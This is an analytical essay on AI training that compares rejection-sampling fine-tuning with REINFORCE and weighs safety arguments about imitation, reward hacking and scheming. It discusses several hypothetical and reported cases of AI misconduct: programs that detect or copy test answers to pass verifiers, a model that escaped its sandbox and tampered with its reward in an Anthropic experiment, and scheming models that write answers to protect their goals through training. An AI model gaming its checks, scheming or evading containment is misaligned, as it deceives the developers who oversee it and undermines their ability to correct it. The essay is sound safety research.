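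In the example, if the baseline is 0.25 and training keeps reusing samples from the original model, the total weights on A, B and C are 0.15, 0.0375 and −0.1875. Because these weights sum to zero, the gradient on each softmax logit equals its weight at every step, however much the model has changed. C's logit therefore keeps falling at the same speed even when C is very unlikely.

With fresh samples, the push on C's logit shrinks as C becomes less likely, because the model samples C less often. Once C's probability falls to 0.001, the average push is about −0.001, compared with −0.1875 when the samples come from the old file.

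Continually lowering the probability of text the model would no longer write does no harm in a model with three separate logits, since the pass rate approaches 1. But a language model's answers share parameters, so these updates also disturb its other answers. Le Roux and colleagues describe the end result as degenerate behaviour.

They also make precise what a baseline does to stale samples, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

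KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when π gives little probability to answers that q often produces. With rewards of 0 and 1, their result says that training on samples from μ with baseline b minimizes

p₀ × KL(accepted samples ‖ π) − b × KL(μ ‖ π)

up to a constant. The first term is the RFT loss. The second pushes the model away from its earlier self if b is positive and towards it if b is negative. At π = μ the second term has zero slope, which recovers the result that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged with fresh samples.

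Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives successes the full weight they have in supervised fine-tuning and gives failures the importance weight π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. In the example, C's weight drops to 0.53 when its probability reaches 0.4 and to about 0.001 when its probability reaches 0.001, so the push against it fades much as it would with fresh samples. The TOPR paper describes deleting failures altogether as stable but wasteful, because it keeps the model close to the one that produced the file until the developers sample again.

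### Fitting the whole file or taking small steps

The accepted samples in the example consist of A and B in the ratio 4 to 1. If the developers train the model until it reproduces the proportions in this file, it gives A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability zero. When they sample again, every answer passes the filter, so the new file has the same expected proportions as the old one. The first round raises the share of hacks from 5% to 20%, and further rounds with the same filter leave it there on average.

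Repeated rounds remove hacks that the verifier sometimes catches, but not those it always approves. If the verifier caught the hack half the time, fully fitting each new file would double the odds of A over B every round, from 4 to 1 at the start to 8 to 1 after one round and 16 to 1 after two.

Small steps on fresh samples end up somewhere else, even with a verifier that approves A and B every time. The average REINFORCE push on an approved answer's logit is π(y)(1 − p), so it is larger for the answer that is already commoner. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The rate at which this logarithm grows, per unit of learning rate, is therefore

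change in log(π(A)/π(B)) = (1 − p)(π(A) − π(B))

This starts at 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. RFT with fresh samples multiplies the rate by 1/p, so it follows the same path faster. The whole path for very small steps can be worked out exactly. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, their sum stays constant, and so does exp(−θ) for B minus exp(−θ) for A, where θ is the answer's logit. These two facts fix the shares at every pass rate:

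| Pass rate | Share of A | Share of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 51 |

The hack's share rises to a little over 7%, then falls as the correct program displaces it. This is much better than the 20% from full fitting, but it depends entirely on the correct program starting with the higher probability. If the starting probabilities of A and B were swapped, the same steps would produce a model that hacks 97% of the time.

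Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same effect for GRPO. Their formula replaces 1 − p with the weight that GRPO gives a success. They add that reinforcement learning with binary rewards does not distinguish among models that always pass, since each has the maximum expected reward. Which of these models training reaches depends on the path it takes.

Chance also affects which correct answer training favors. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, three correct outputs started with equal probabilities, and training still settled on whichever one happened to lead in the early batches. A rare answer may also drop out of the samples. At a 2% share, B appears in only about 15% of batches of eight, and in the other batches it can only lose probability to the answers that do appear.

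In the model of training in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026), by contrast, STaR concentrates probability on one correct answer, while GRPO preserves the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers, except for random drift. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that an answer's probability grows at a rate proportional to both its current probability and how far its score exceeds the average, so two answers with equal scores keep the same ratio. Plain gradient steps on softmax logits do not follow this rule, which explains why Lochab and colleagues find that the ratio widens under GRPO.

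The contrast between STaR and GRPO is harder to accept. For a single prompt with fresh samples, their gradients point in the same direction on average, so under any one rule for turning gradients into changes of probability, both methods should affect the ratio in the same way. The contrast seems to come from the scores the paper assigns, since a correct answer's score rises with its own probability under STaR but not under GRPO.

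Neither model is enough to predict what a large network will do. Lochab and colleagues treat all solutions that share a strategy as one answer, but a network can write the same strategy in many ways. Training on one of them makes the others more likely, by an amount that depends on the network's parameters. The arithmetic does show that the training schedule alone can determine whether a tolerated hack spreads or dies out.

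### Policy gradient as alternating projections

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a geometric account that connects full fitting with small steps. They want to explain why reinforcement learning tends to leave a model close to where it started. With rewards of 0 and 1, they describe training as two operations that alternate:

1. Among all distributions that always pass the verifier, find the q closest to the current model, in the sense of the smallest KL(q ‖ π).
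2. Among all the distributions that the network can represent, find the π closest to q, again by the smallest KL(q ‖ π).

Filtering performs the first operation exactly. For any q that always passes, KL(q ‖ π) equals KL(q ‖ accepted samples) − log p. Since log p does not depend on q, the divergence from π is smallest when q is the distribution of accepted samples. In the example, the 4 to 1 mixture of correct programs and hacks has a divergence of log 4 ≈ 1.39 from the original model. Correct programs alone have a larger divergence, log 5 ≈ 1.61, so the passing distribution closest to the original model includes the hacks.

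Training with cross-entropy loss on the accepted samples performs the second operation, because it is equivalent to minimizing KL(q ‖ π) over π. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that alternating the two operations converges to the model closest to the starting point among those that always pass.

The conclusion holds only if the second operation is exact in every round, or at least if its errors have a finite sum. It also requires the model family to have the geometry of an exponential family, which they acknowledge neural networks generally do not have. Even in the simple case, one of their conditions needs loosening. They assume both that the model gives every answer some probability and that it can pass every time, and these conflict unless the second means only that the pass rate can get arbitrarily close to 1.

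Full fitting meets the theorem's condition on errors, since the example reaches 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in one round. Policy gradient takes only one step towards q before it samples again. With small steps in softmax logits, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply, and the policy moves towards A alone, at 1.61 instead of 1.39. The theorem fits expert iteration with thorough training in each round better than it fits REINFORCE.

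The looser claim that sampling from the model keeps training near its starting point is better supported in this case. A model that always hacked would be at a distance of log 20 ≈ 3.00 from the original model, and small training steps from the original move away from the always-hacking model. Cross-entropy training alone would not prevent the model from learning to always hack if someone else supplied a file containing only hacks.

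### Differences in the training code

Some differences are unrelated to how developers choose samples. For example, dividing each answer's loss by its length can matter more than the choice between RFT and REINFORCE.

Suppose the correct program has 200 tokens and the hack has 20, and the two differ from the first token. Dividing each program's loss by its length gives a hack ten times the weight of a correct program at that token. The file contains four correct programs for every hack, but a model that fits it completely will then hack 71% of the time. If the loss is summed over tokens instead, the model will hack 20% of the time.

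Clipping, which PPO and GRPO use, takes effect only after the first gradient step. A successful sample stops contributing to the gradient once π(y)/μ(y) exceeds 1 + ε, and a failed sample stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and each program is treated as a single token. The successful programs A and B, which start at probabilities 0.2 and 0.05, stop contributing above 0.24 and 0.06. The failed program C, which starts at 0.75, stops below 0.60. RFT doesn't clip, so further training on the same samples can move the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

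The two limits need not be equal. In preliminary experiments for *BAPO* (2025), raising the upper limit let the update include more low-probability tokens from successful answers, which improved performance and slowed the loss of variety in the model's outputs. Loosening the lower limit let in more low-probability tokens from failures, which hurt performance and made the outputs lose variety faster. This fits the analysis by Le Roux and colleagues, in which the danger comes from continuing to lower the probability of text that is already unlikely.

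A KL penalty penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model, often the one that training started from. The penalty's slope is zero at the reference, so it doesn't change the first step when training starts there. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) solves one round of GRPO with such a penalty exactly. The solution multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by one factor and that of every failure by a smaller one. A and B therefore keep their original 4 to 1 ratio, however weak the penalty is, whereas small steps without a penalty widen it. Full fitting also preserves this ratio, but a finished round with a KL penalty leaves some failures.

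Supervised training can use a KL penalty too. Zhu and colleagues add one to Wu and colleagues' loss, which weights each token by its current probability. They show that this weighting tightens the lower bound but concentrates training on answers that are already likely, so the model drifts. After training on 10,000 medical exam questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.19 points below its starting score without the penalty and 10.65 points above it with the penalty. The model trained on fixed answers instead of its own samples, so the result shows that drift can be a problem for cross-entropy training but doesn't measure how much it affects RFT.

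STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model in each round, so from the second round on, they train the base model on samples from a newer model. Even the first training step in these rounds therefore no longer equals a REINFORCE step. Suppose one training step has taken the model to probabilities of about 0.47, 0.075 and 0.46. Its accepted samples are 86% A and 14% B. Training the base model on them pushes its logits by 0.66, 0.09 and −0.75, while its own accepted samples would push them by 0.60, 0.15 and −0.75.

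If the developers fit the new file completely, the restart makes no difference in the three-answer model, because training ends at the file's proportions from any starting point. If they fit it only partly, the restart discards the parameter changes from earlier rounds but keeps the influence of those changes on the data.

The table groups these differences by where a developer would change them. Either method can use most of the entries under "loss" and follow most of the schedules.

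| Difference | Where it belongs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which gives failures negative weight | Loss | Only the noise if samples are fresh; can push failures down without limit if they are stale |
| Importance weights | Loss | Nothing if samples are fresh; correct the average update on stale samples but add noise |
| Averaging over each answer's tokens | Loss | Favours short accepted answers |
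| Clipping | Loss | Nothing on the first step; later stops the push on answers that have moved far |
| KL penalty | Loss | Nothing on the first step from the reference model; later pulls towards it |
| Many steps on one saved file | Sampling schedule | Replaces the pass rate with a lower bound |
| Fitting each file completely | Sampling schedule | Keeps the proportions among answers that always pass |
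| Fresh samples before every small step | Sampling schedule | Widens the lead of the commoner accepted answer, at least in softmax logits |
| Restarting from the base model | Sampling schedule | Breaks the equality at the first step from the second round on |

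## The view that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning

Many people who work on AI safety think training a model by imitation is safer than reinforcement learning. They give at least four reasons. Depending on the reason, they assume that the demonstrator is human, that whoever chose the training label had not seen the model's output, or that the dataset stays fixed during training. RFT has the same loss function as imitation but does not meet all of these assumptions, so each reason has to be checked separately for RFT.

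### Doing only what the demonstrator would do

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has given the simplest reason to think imitation is safer. An imitator won't deliberately do anything its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas a model trained on human ratings may find very creative ways to get reward, some of them harmful. But he suspects that the two kinds of model are about equally dangerous when they are equally useful, and he is not persuaded by the informal arguments that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce scheming.

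The word "deliberately" allows for mistakes. A model that copies honest programmers will still write some broken programs, and one may occasionally pass the tests for a bad reason, but imitation doesn't encourage such programs. In the three-answer example, a human demonstration of the correct program (A) lowers the logit of the hack (B), whereas REINFORCE and RFT both raise it on average.

The demonstrator in RFT is an earlier version of the model, filtered to remove the answers that the verifier rejected. A fifth of the remaining answers are hacks, so a student can copy this demonstrator perfectly and still hack the tests.

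With repeated rounds, the demonstrator changes too. Suppose a model uses some trick in one answer out of a thousand, and the verifier approves the trick every time but the model's other answers only 10% of the time. If the developers fit the model fully to each new file, every round multiplies the odds of the trick by ten. Its share of the model's answers rises from 0.1% to about 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91%. The student imitated its demonstrator exactly in all four rounds, yet the process turned a rare, odd way of getting reward into the model's usual behavior, which is the danger Christiano associates with reinforcement learning.

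The argument still has some force if developers start from a model that imitates people and run one round with a mild filter, because most of the accepted text is still roughly what a person might have written. But the protection comes from the filter being mild, and a harsher filter with the same loss would remove it.

### A label chosen without seeing the answer

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that supervised learning can prevent reward hacking in an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In the design the post discusses, a random subset of the questions becomes training data, and nobody reads the oracle's answers to those. A program computes the loss as the distance between each hidden answer and a training label. If the program is secure and nothing else sees the answer, the oracle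 has no judge to fool.

The design also rules out self-confirming predictions. An oracle might predict that a bank will fail, and customers who read the prediction might withdraw their money and make it come true. An oracle whose prediction stays hidden until the outcome is known can't score well this way.

Wei Dai points out that in supervised learning the model must have no causal influence on the label, a premise people usually take for granted. Whoever writes the label may see the question but not the model's answer.

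Alex Turner objected in the comments that the loss comes from a physical machine. A capable enough system might tamper with that machine, so relying on a secure grader has the same problems as relying on a secure box to hold a dangerous system. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimize for tampering, so the danger would have to come from goals the model itself had acquired. Wei Dai then pointed out that a model that wanted its answer to match the label could also do this by changing the label.

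He later weakened his original claim. A distance calculation is usually simpler than a reward calculation, and so harder to hack, but he was no longer sure that anyone should depend on this for safety. He still held that supervised learning differs in that it doesn't explore. A reinforcement learner can find a hack by trial and error, whereas a supervised learner would find one only if it were pursuing a low loss as a goal of its own.

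RFT does not meet the premise, because its training labels are the model's own outputs, used only if they pass the verifier. In the comments, Wei Dai groups this kind of supervised learning, where labels are created after looking at the output, with reinforcement learning as options that lack his precautions. RFT also explores, because it samples from the model, so it can find hacks by chance as easily as REINFORCE can.

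In the program-writing example, the cross-entropy calculation correctly measures how much probability the model gives to the text of program B. The hack had already got past the unit tests when the developers assembled the file.

An answer key partly helps. Whoever wrote down 43 for the baker problem hadn't seen the model's answers, so the final number is an independent label. The working has no such label, which is how "4 × 12 = 46" got into the training file. The more of the answer the key determines, the less room there is for a hack. If the verifier required a word-for-word match with a human solution, every accepted sample would be text a person had already written, and Wei Dai's argument would apply in full. But there would then be little reason to use RFT, since the developers could train on the human solutions directly.

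### Would an imitator of humans seek power?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a highly advanced supervised learner that imitates humans would very likely not take total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few people who gained it would accept extinction. A system that did both would therefore be imitating people very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

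No human has ever been able to take total control, so history is poor evidence of what an imitator would do if it could. This weakens the historical part of the argument, but a system that only learns to act like people may never gain that ability. The claim that few people would accept extinction also doesn't depend on the historical record.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, most of which describe a goal-directed part inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. Two are from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the others are from Christiano, Gwern Branwen, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and David Krueger (*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, 2019).

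| Origin | Objection | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | To predict people well, the imitator must choose what to think about. The part that chooses has a goal, and controlling humanity would help it reach that goal. | This part only needs to know how its choices affect the prediction. A belief that it can act on the outside world would be more complicated and would explain its past experience no better. |
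| Christiano, 2016 | The imitator may take seriously the idea that unknown intelligent beings are producing its data. It would then repeat any "mistakes" they planted to gain influence over our world. | The beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds. It is simpler to suppose that the data comes from that range directly, without any beings. |
| Krueger, 2019 | "Achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator may learn the simpler one. | The simpler rule fits the data badly, because humans don't take over the world just to make sure of X. |
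| Branwen, 2022 | The imitator may conclude that its text belongs to a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. | The human author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of that author won't produce a working plan. |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Simulating human planning requires an ability to plan, and a planner would discover that control over humans is useful. | Human planning is less thorough than that, and working out a plan doesn't carry it out. |
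| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A part with its own goals may imitate well during training, so that training leaves it alone, and pursue its goals afterwards. | It has little reason to form beliefs about a world that continues after the next training update. It also contributes nothing except approving the work of the part that does the imitating, so training would wear it away. |

The replies to Krueger and to Hubinger and colleagues are the most relevant to RFT because they depend most on humans having written the text.

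Krueger worries that a good imitator of human decisions should recover the planning process behind them. Cohen and Hutter answer that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. Their answer would not work for a dataset that happened to contain only optimally planned actions, but they don't see how anyone could build one, because people generally can't recognize optimal plans.

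RFT moves some way towards a dataset of optimal plans. The verifier can check whether a plan succeeds, though not whether it is optimal, and RFT discards the plans that fail. In the example, the accepted samples include both honest programs and programs that detect the tests. "Write what passes the tests" describes these samples better than "write what an honest programmer would write".

The reply to Hubinger and colleagues rests on the claim that a scheming part of the model could do little during training. To protect its own parameters, it would have to control the updates. Cohen and Hutter argue that it can't do this when the target is human text, because its only viable choice is to let the human-like output through.

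In RFT, however, the model writes the text it will later train on. Any answer the verifier would approve is a viable choice, and different choices lead to different updates. A model with its own aims could include reasoning that supports those aims in its correct answers, since fine-tuning on an accepted answer reinforces the reasoning along with the result. This does not make scheming likely, because the model would already need to have such aims and know a good deal about its training. But the reply that the model has only one viable choice no longer works.

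The replies to Yudkowsky are weaker for agents. In an accepted agent run, the environment carried out the model's commands, and the model could read the results before choosing its next command. Knowing how its commands affect the environment therefore helps the model write text that passes the filter.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which are trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". By that standard, RFT belongs with reinforcement learning, because its verifier checks whether an answer is good enough and no step checks whether a human might have written it.

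### Reading the dataset before training

Roger Dearnaley (2025) makes a more practical argument in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, where he describes reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater. The learner will almost certainly exploit a flaw in the ratings if doing so earns a better score than it deserves and is no harder than behaving well. An online rater, which scores answers during training, is at a particular disadvantage because it has to work fast, without human help, and score whatever kind of output the learner moves towards.

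Someone who curates a dataset has an easier job. The filter only has to work on the examples in the dataset, and people have time to help with the hard cases. If the trained model misbehaves, they can look for the documents responsible, edit them and train again. Dearnaley adds that a model trained on data that is 99% good should behave well around 99% of the time in situations like those in the data, because the cross-entropy loss matches the model to its data and gives it no incentive to favor the bad 1%.

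He uses this to argue for safety pretraining, which means including many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour in the pretraining data and then asking the model for the good kind. The results he relies on come from *Safety Pretraining*, by Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues. A commenter on Dearnaley's post summarized the main numbers, which are the percentages of attacks that got harmful output from a model:

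| Model | Before safety fine-tuning | After safety fine-tuning | After further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, with harmfulness filtering during generation | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Safety pretraining does best at every stage, though harmless fine-tuning undoes much of the later safety training in all three cases. These results support curating data early, but they don't show that curation is safer than reinforcement learning, which, as Dearnaley acknowledges, the experiment didn't include.

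Another commenter disputes the 99% rule. Deliberately poisoned examples can influence a model far more than their share of the data would suggest, and a prompt that asks a model to act as a capable assistant already moves it some way from its pretraining data. A third commenter doubts that the method matters much when the purpose is the same. A dataset of answers that people like would probably teach a model to flatter them, much as training on their ratings would.

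Dearnaley's own proposal is close to RFT. He suggests replacing the rater with a classifier that labels each recorded episode as good enough or not, training the model on a large set of these labeled episodes, and then asking it for good ones. He expects the result to be "functionally equivalent" to reinforcement learning but easier to predict from the dataset. His method becomes RFT if the developers sample the episodes from the model they are training and delete the failures instead of labeling them.

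Part of his argument also applies to RFT. After filtering and before fine-tuning, developers can read the accepted samples, run slower checks on them, and remove any hacks that the verifier missed. In the program-writing example, a fifth of the accepted programs are hacks, so a reviewer who reads 50 accepted programs at random should see about ten hacks. The chance of seeing none is about one in 70,000.

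Rare hacks are harder to catch. If 1% of the programs in the file are hacks, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. A reviewer would need to read about 300 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing a hack, and would then have to recognize it. A small team could read all of the roughly 4,000 agent runs that *ActICL* uses for each model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses about a million examples, so developers would have to read only a sample or have another model do the reading.

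Reading the file also works better against reward hacking than against scheming, since a schemer's answer may have no flaws. The reviewer could catch a schemer only if the recorded reasoning revealed its aims.

The claim that the filter only has to work on a fixed dataset holds for one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Over repeated rounds, the dataset changes along with the model that generates it. The 99% rule is similarly limited because it covers only training on the filtered dataset. In the program-writing example, the filter has already raised the share of hacks from 5% to 20% before that training starts.

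Developers can inspect the data in rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) because it pauses between sampling and training to build a large file. A reinforcement learning program could also save each batch and wait for someone to read it, but this would be very slow because the program may need a new batch every few updates. If developers shorten RFT's rounds until each file is a single batch, RFT loses this advantage, even though its loss is still cross-entropy.

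### Human data that was selected by its results

Defenders of imitation can reasonably reply that they meant imitation of humans. Cohen and Hutter define their subject that way, and Wei Dai requires labels that the model has not influenced. RFT is therefore a counterexample only to the looser claim that a model is safe because its developers trained it with an imitation loss.

Cohen's other work makes the reply more convincing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) classify all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. They don't consider these models imitators, even though most of the training text came from people. They also show that if the predictive model is a Bayesian imitation of someone trustworthy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced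 agent. This result doesn't apply directly to RFT, because it is about agents with a KL penalty, but it is a reason to be cautious about defending RFT on the grounds that the model stays close to its human-trained starting point.

If safety depends on humans having written the text, it also matters how someone chose the text. Dearnaley imagines a transcript of every thought, word, email and action of a successful startup founder over several years. A reinforcement learner could use it by counting each funding round or rise in sales as a reward. A supervised learner could train on the transcript directly. But somebody picked this founder because the company succeeded, so the supervised learner's data has also been filtered for success.

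Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 founders deceive their investors. Thirty of the deceivers and 90 of the 900 honest founders succeed. A dataset of successful founders then contains 30 deceivers out of 120, or 25%, although deceivers are only 10% of all founders. The same calculation applies to accepted samples in RFT, with the model's answers in place of founders and passing the verifier in place of success.

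Dearnaley proposes that people and AI tools label the passages of the transcript where the founder acted unwisely or immorally, and comment on what the founder should have done. This would help to the extent that these reviewers notice the deception. A founder who fooled investors may also fool the reviewers, unless the transcript includes the founder's thoughts.

Much ordinary human data has already been through some selection of this kind. Referees accepted the published papers, readers upvoted the popular posts, and the code in well-run projects passed its tests. This selection is usually milder than in RFT, and people wrote the text without any model's involvement, so an imitator cannot influence the labels it trains on.

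Such data hardly weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is unlikely to cause extinction, because no founder has taken control of humanity. Christiano's point also remains true, but it is less reassuring, because what the demonstrator would do now includes whatever helped the successful founders succeed.

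## The view that filtering carries the risk whatever the loss

A dataset of successful founders contains disproportionately many deceivers, even though nobody used reinforcement learning to assemble it. This suggests another view, that the risk comes from choosing which outputs to learn from and depends little on the loss developers use afterwards.

The best support for this view is that the two methods share a gradient. If a hack passes the unit tests, replacing the reward with a cross-entropy loss doesn't correct the mistake, but better tests would correct it under both methods.

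Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much harm flawed verifiers can do. The company trains its Claude models in environments, each of which combines a task, tools and a way of scoring the result. For the experiment, it trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off system meant to contain it), attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

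Anthropic does not report running the experiment with RFT. Its result supports the claim that the verifier matters, but so far only the algebra supports the claim that the loss doesn't matter.

### An argument about banning reinforcement learning

Christiano made a similar point in the comments under his post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). In the post, he argues that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they work in steps that people can understand and judge. He adds that using such agents to supply the feedback for reinforcement learning has long seemed to him the easiest path to safety.

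Michael Cohen, who later wrote the paper on imitation with Hutter, accepted the first claim but thought it counted against the second. His side of the exchange also appears in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*. He argued that reinforcement learning over long tasks is a different route to superhuman systems, and that it encourages a capable enough agent to interfere with its own feedback. He proposed laws against reinforcement learning beyond some level of capability. He thought countries could accept such laws because imitators would already be bringing them rapid growth and, in large numbers, could help enforce the ban. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, objected that a single country that ignored such an agreement could become the world's leading economic power within ten years.

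Christiano's objection was that "no RL" is a poor place to draw the line, because "it still leaves you with a lot of reward-hacking". He gave three examples:

- **Planning against a model.** A program generates many candidate plans and carries out the one that a learned model scores highest.
- **Predicting reward.** Developers use supervised learning to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the system then takes the action with the highest prediction.
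- **Expert iteration.** Developers repeatedly train a model on its own successful outputs.

He wrote that preventing all of these would require close monitoring of every use of AI, not just training runs. He also doubted that a ban would do much to prevent deceptive alignment, a common name for scheming. He suggested that a limit on model size would be easier to enforce.

His example of expert iteration holds because the two methods share a gradient. If a law banned REINFORCE but allowed RFT, developers could sample a fresh batch, delete the failures, take one supervised step on the rest, and repeat. On average, they would make the same updates the law was meant to prevent.

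The identity doesn't cover his example of planning, since planning doesn't change any parameters, but planning can have the same effect on behaviour. In the program-writing example, a script that samples from the original model until a program passes the tests returns a hack 20% of the time. The model hacks at the same rate after RFT has fully fitted the accepted samples.

Cohen wanted developers to rely on systems that imitate people, so he could answer that a law should require this directly instead of banning reinforcement learning. Such a law would prohibit RFT, because its training text comes from a model, but it would also prohibit a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. Christiano also expected pure imitation to perform too poorly to compete.

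### Scoring consequences or scoring actions

Christiano thinks some kinds of reinforcement learning are riskier than others. In what he calls process-based reinforcement learning, the reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation of it, perhaps after reading a justification or consulting AI assistants, and not on what happens when someone carries it out. He thinks this has roughly the same risk profile as imitation and may be more competitive.

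A related method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Filan (2025) discussed in an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacks by training each action against a person's sense of whether the action is generally good. An update to *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* gives MONA as a newer name for the idea discussed there.

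Developers can use RFT for either process-based or outcome-based training, because the two differ in what the verifier checks. Suppose a coding agent copies the expected results from the test file in 10% of its runs and passes in all of them. In the other 90% it writes an honest program and passes 20% of the time. The overall pass rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. If the developers keep every run that passes, the agent copied from the test file in 0.10/0.28, or 36%, of the accepted runs.

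Now suppose an overseer judges each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and the developers train on each approved action separately. The gradient for an action a in situation s is

E[r(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where r is 1 if the overseer approves and 0 otherwise. RFT divides this by the approval rate in that situation, as before. If the overseer approves of opening the file as often as of any alternative, the average push on that step is zero, even though opening it leads to a higher score later. If the overseer always rejects it, both methods make it rarer. The overseer also gets a chance to reject the program with the copied results.

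Most RFT for agents is on the outcome side of this distinction, since it keeps or drops whole runs by their final result.

Cohen agreed with Christiano about process-based training "in a sense", but he was stricter about what counts as carrying out an action. If the overseer discusses a proposal with a large group of people and AI assistants, the proposal has already had consequences, and a model could learn to write proposals that sway the group. Cohen thought training that ignored such effects would be safe enough to prevent extinction, though he didn't know how strictly it would have to ignore them. He still thought changing the objective was more likely to cause problems than building larger imitators, though he didn't think problems were particularly likely in either case. Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if process-based training turned out to increase the risk of deceptive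 alignment in equally capable models.

### What an approved answer strengthens

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, contrary to a common view. He says that reward instead "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network. For example, if an agent is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever in the network recognized the trash, sought it out and put it away.

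His account applies just as well to RFT. In plain REINFORCE, the reward only scales the update and is never an input to the network, so for an approved answer both methods compute the same vector, ∇ log π(y). To compute it, the training program runs the network over the answer again. If the parameters haven't changed since the model wrote the answer, the network repeats the internal calculations that produced it.

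However, the gradient doesn't necessarily strengthen the calculation that led to the answer. It changes the parameters in whatever way makes the text more likely, which may involve other parts of the network. The connection is even weaker in methods such as STaR and ReST-EM, which train the base model on text from a newer model, so training adjusts a different set of parameters from the one that generated the text.

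Turner's account suggests that a risk would remain even with a perfect verifier. A model's reasoning might raise the option of copying the expected test results and reject it before the model writes a correct program. Training on that answer reinforces the reasoning about cheating as well as the program, which may be why models in one experiment hacked more after training on answers without any hacks.

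According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen argued against Turner that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The original form of expert iteration illustrates why, because a search program looked for Hex moves that would score well and the network learned to imitate it. RFT on language models usually has no such search, so nothing in the training loop searches for answers that will score well unless the model itself does.

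### The argument about scheming, premise by premise

A model that knew it was in training could deliberately write answers that pass the filter. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out the classic argument that this might happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the possibility at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The table combines the main premises and shows what each assumes about training.

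| Premise | What it assumes about training |
|---|---|
| The model has goals and makes plans to reach them. | Selection by outcome may encourage this, because planning helps a model pass. |
| Some of its goals concern what happens after the current round of training. | Nothing about the loss. It depends on how goals generalize, although long tasks might encourage such goals. |
| It knows that it is in training and roughly what the verifier approves. | Nothing about the loss. It can learn this from its training text and from clues in the prompt. |
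| It expects that passing now will protect its goals until training can no longer change them, or will gain it influence. | Selection by outcome, because its answers must affect the updates. |
| It gives answers that pass, and training strengthens whatever produced them. | Selection by outcome and a gradient that raises the probability of accepted answers. REINFORCE and RFT have both. |

None of these premises requires the loss function to include a reward. The expectation that passing the filter will protect the model's goals would be correct in RFT because the model's answers become its training data, though it would be mistaken in a model that imitates fixed human text.

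The verifier also can't distinguish a schemer's correct answer from an honest model's if the text is the same. Both answers receive a reward of 1 and produce the same gradient. Training could still favour one kind of model over the other if one passes more often.

Suppose an internal switch makes the model scheme in 1% of its runs and work honestly in the rest. If both kinds of run pass 25% of the time, 1% of the accepted samples come from scheming runs, and neither method changes the share of scheming runs on average. But if scheming makes the model try harder and pass 30% of the time, one fully fitted round of RFT raises that share to about 1.2%. Ten rounds would raise it to about 6% if the pass rates stayed the same.

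REINFORCE pushes in the same direction. Its average push on the logit of the scheming setting is 0.01 × (0.30 − 0.2505), or about 0.0005. RFT's push is about four times as large because RFT divides by the overall pass rate.

Scheming could also make a model worse at its tasks. If its pass rate were 20%, the scheming setting would shrink to about 0.1% after ten rounds. Carlsmith gives the extra reasoning a schemer has to do as one reason training might select against it. Whether that reasoning hurts performance more than trying harder helps is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend much on the choice between REINFORCE and RFT.

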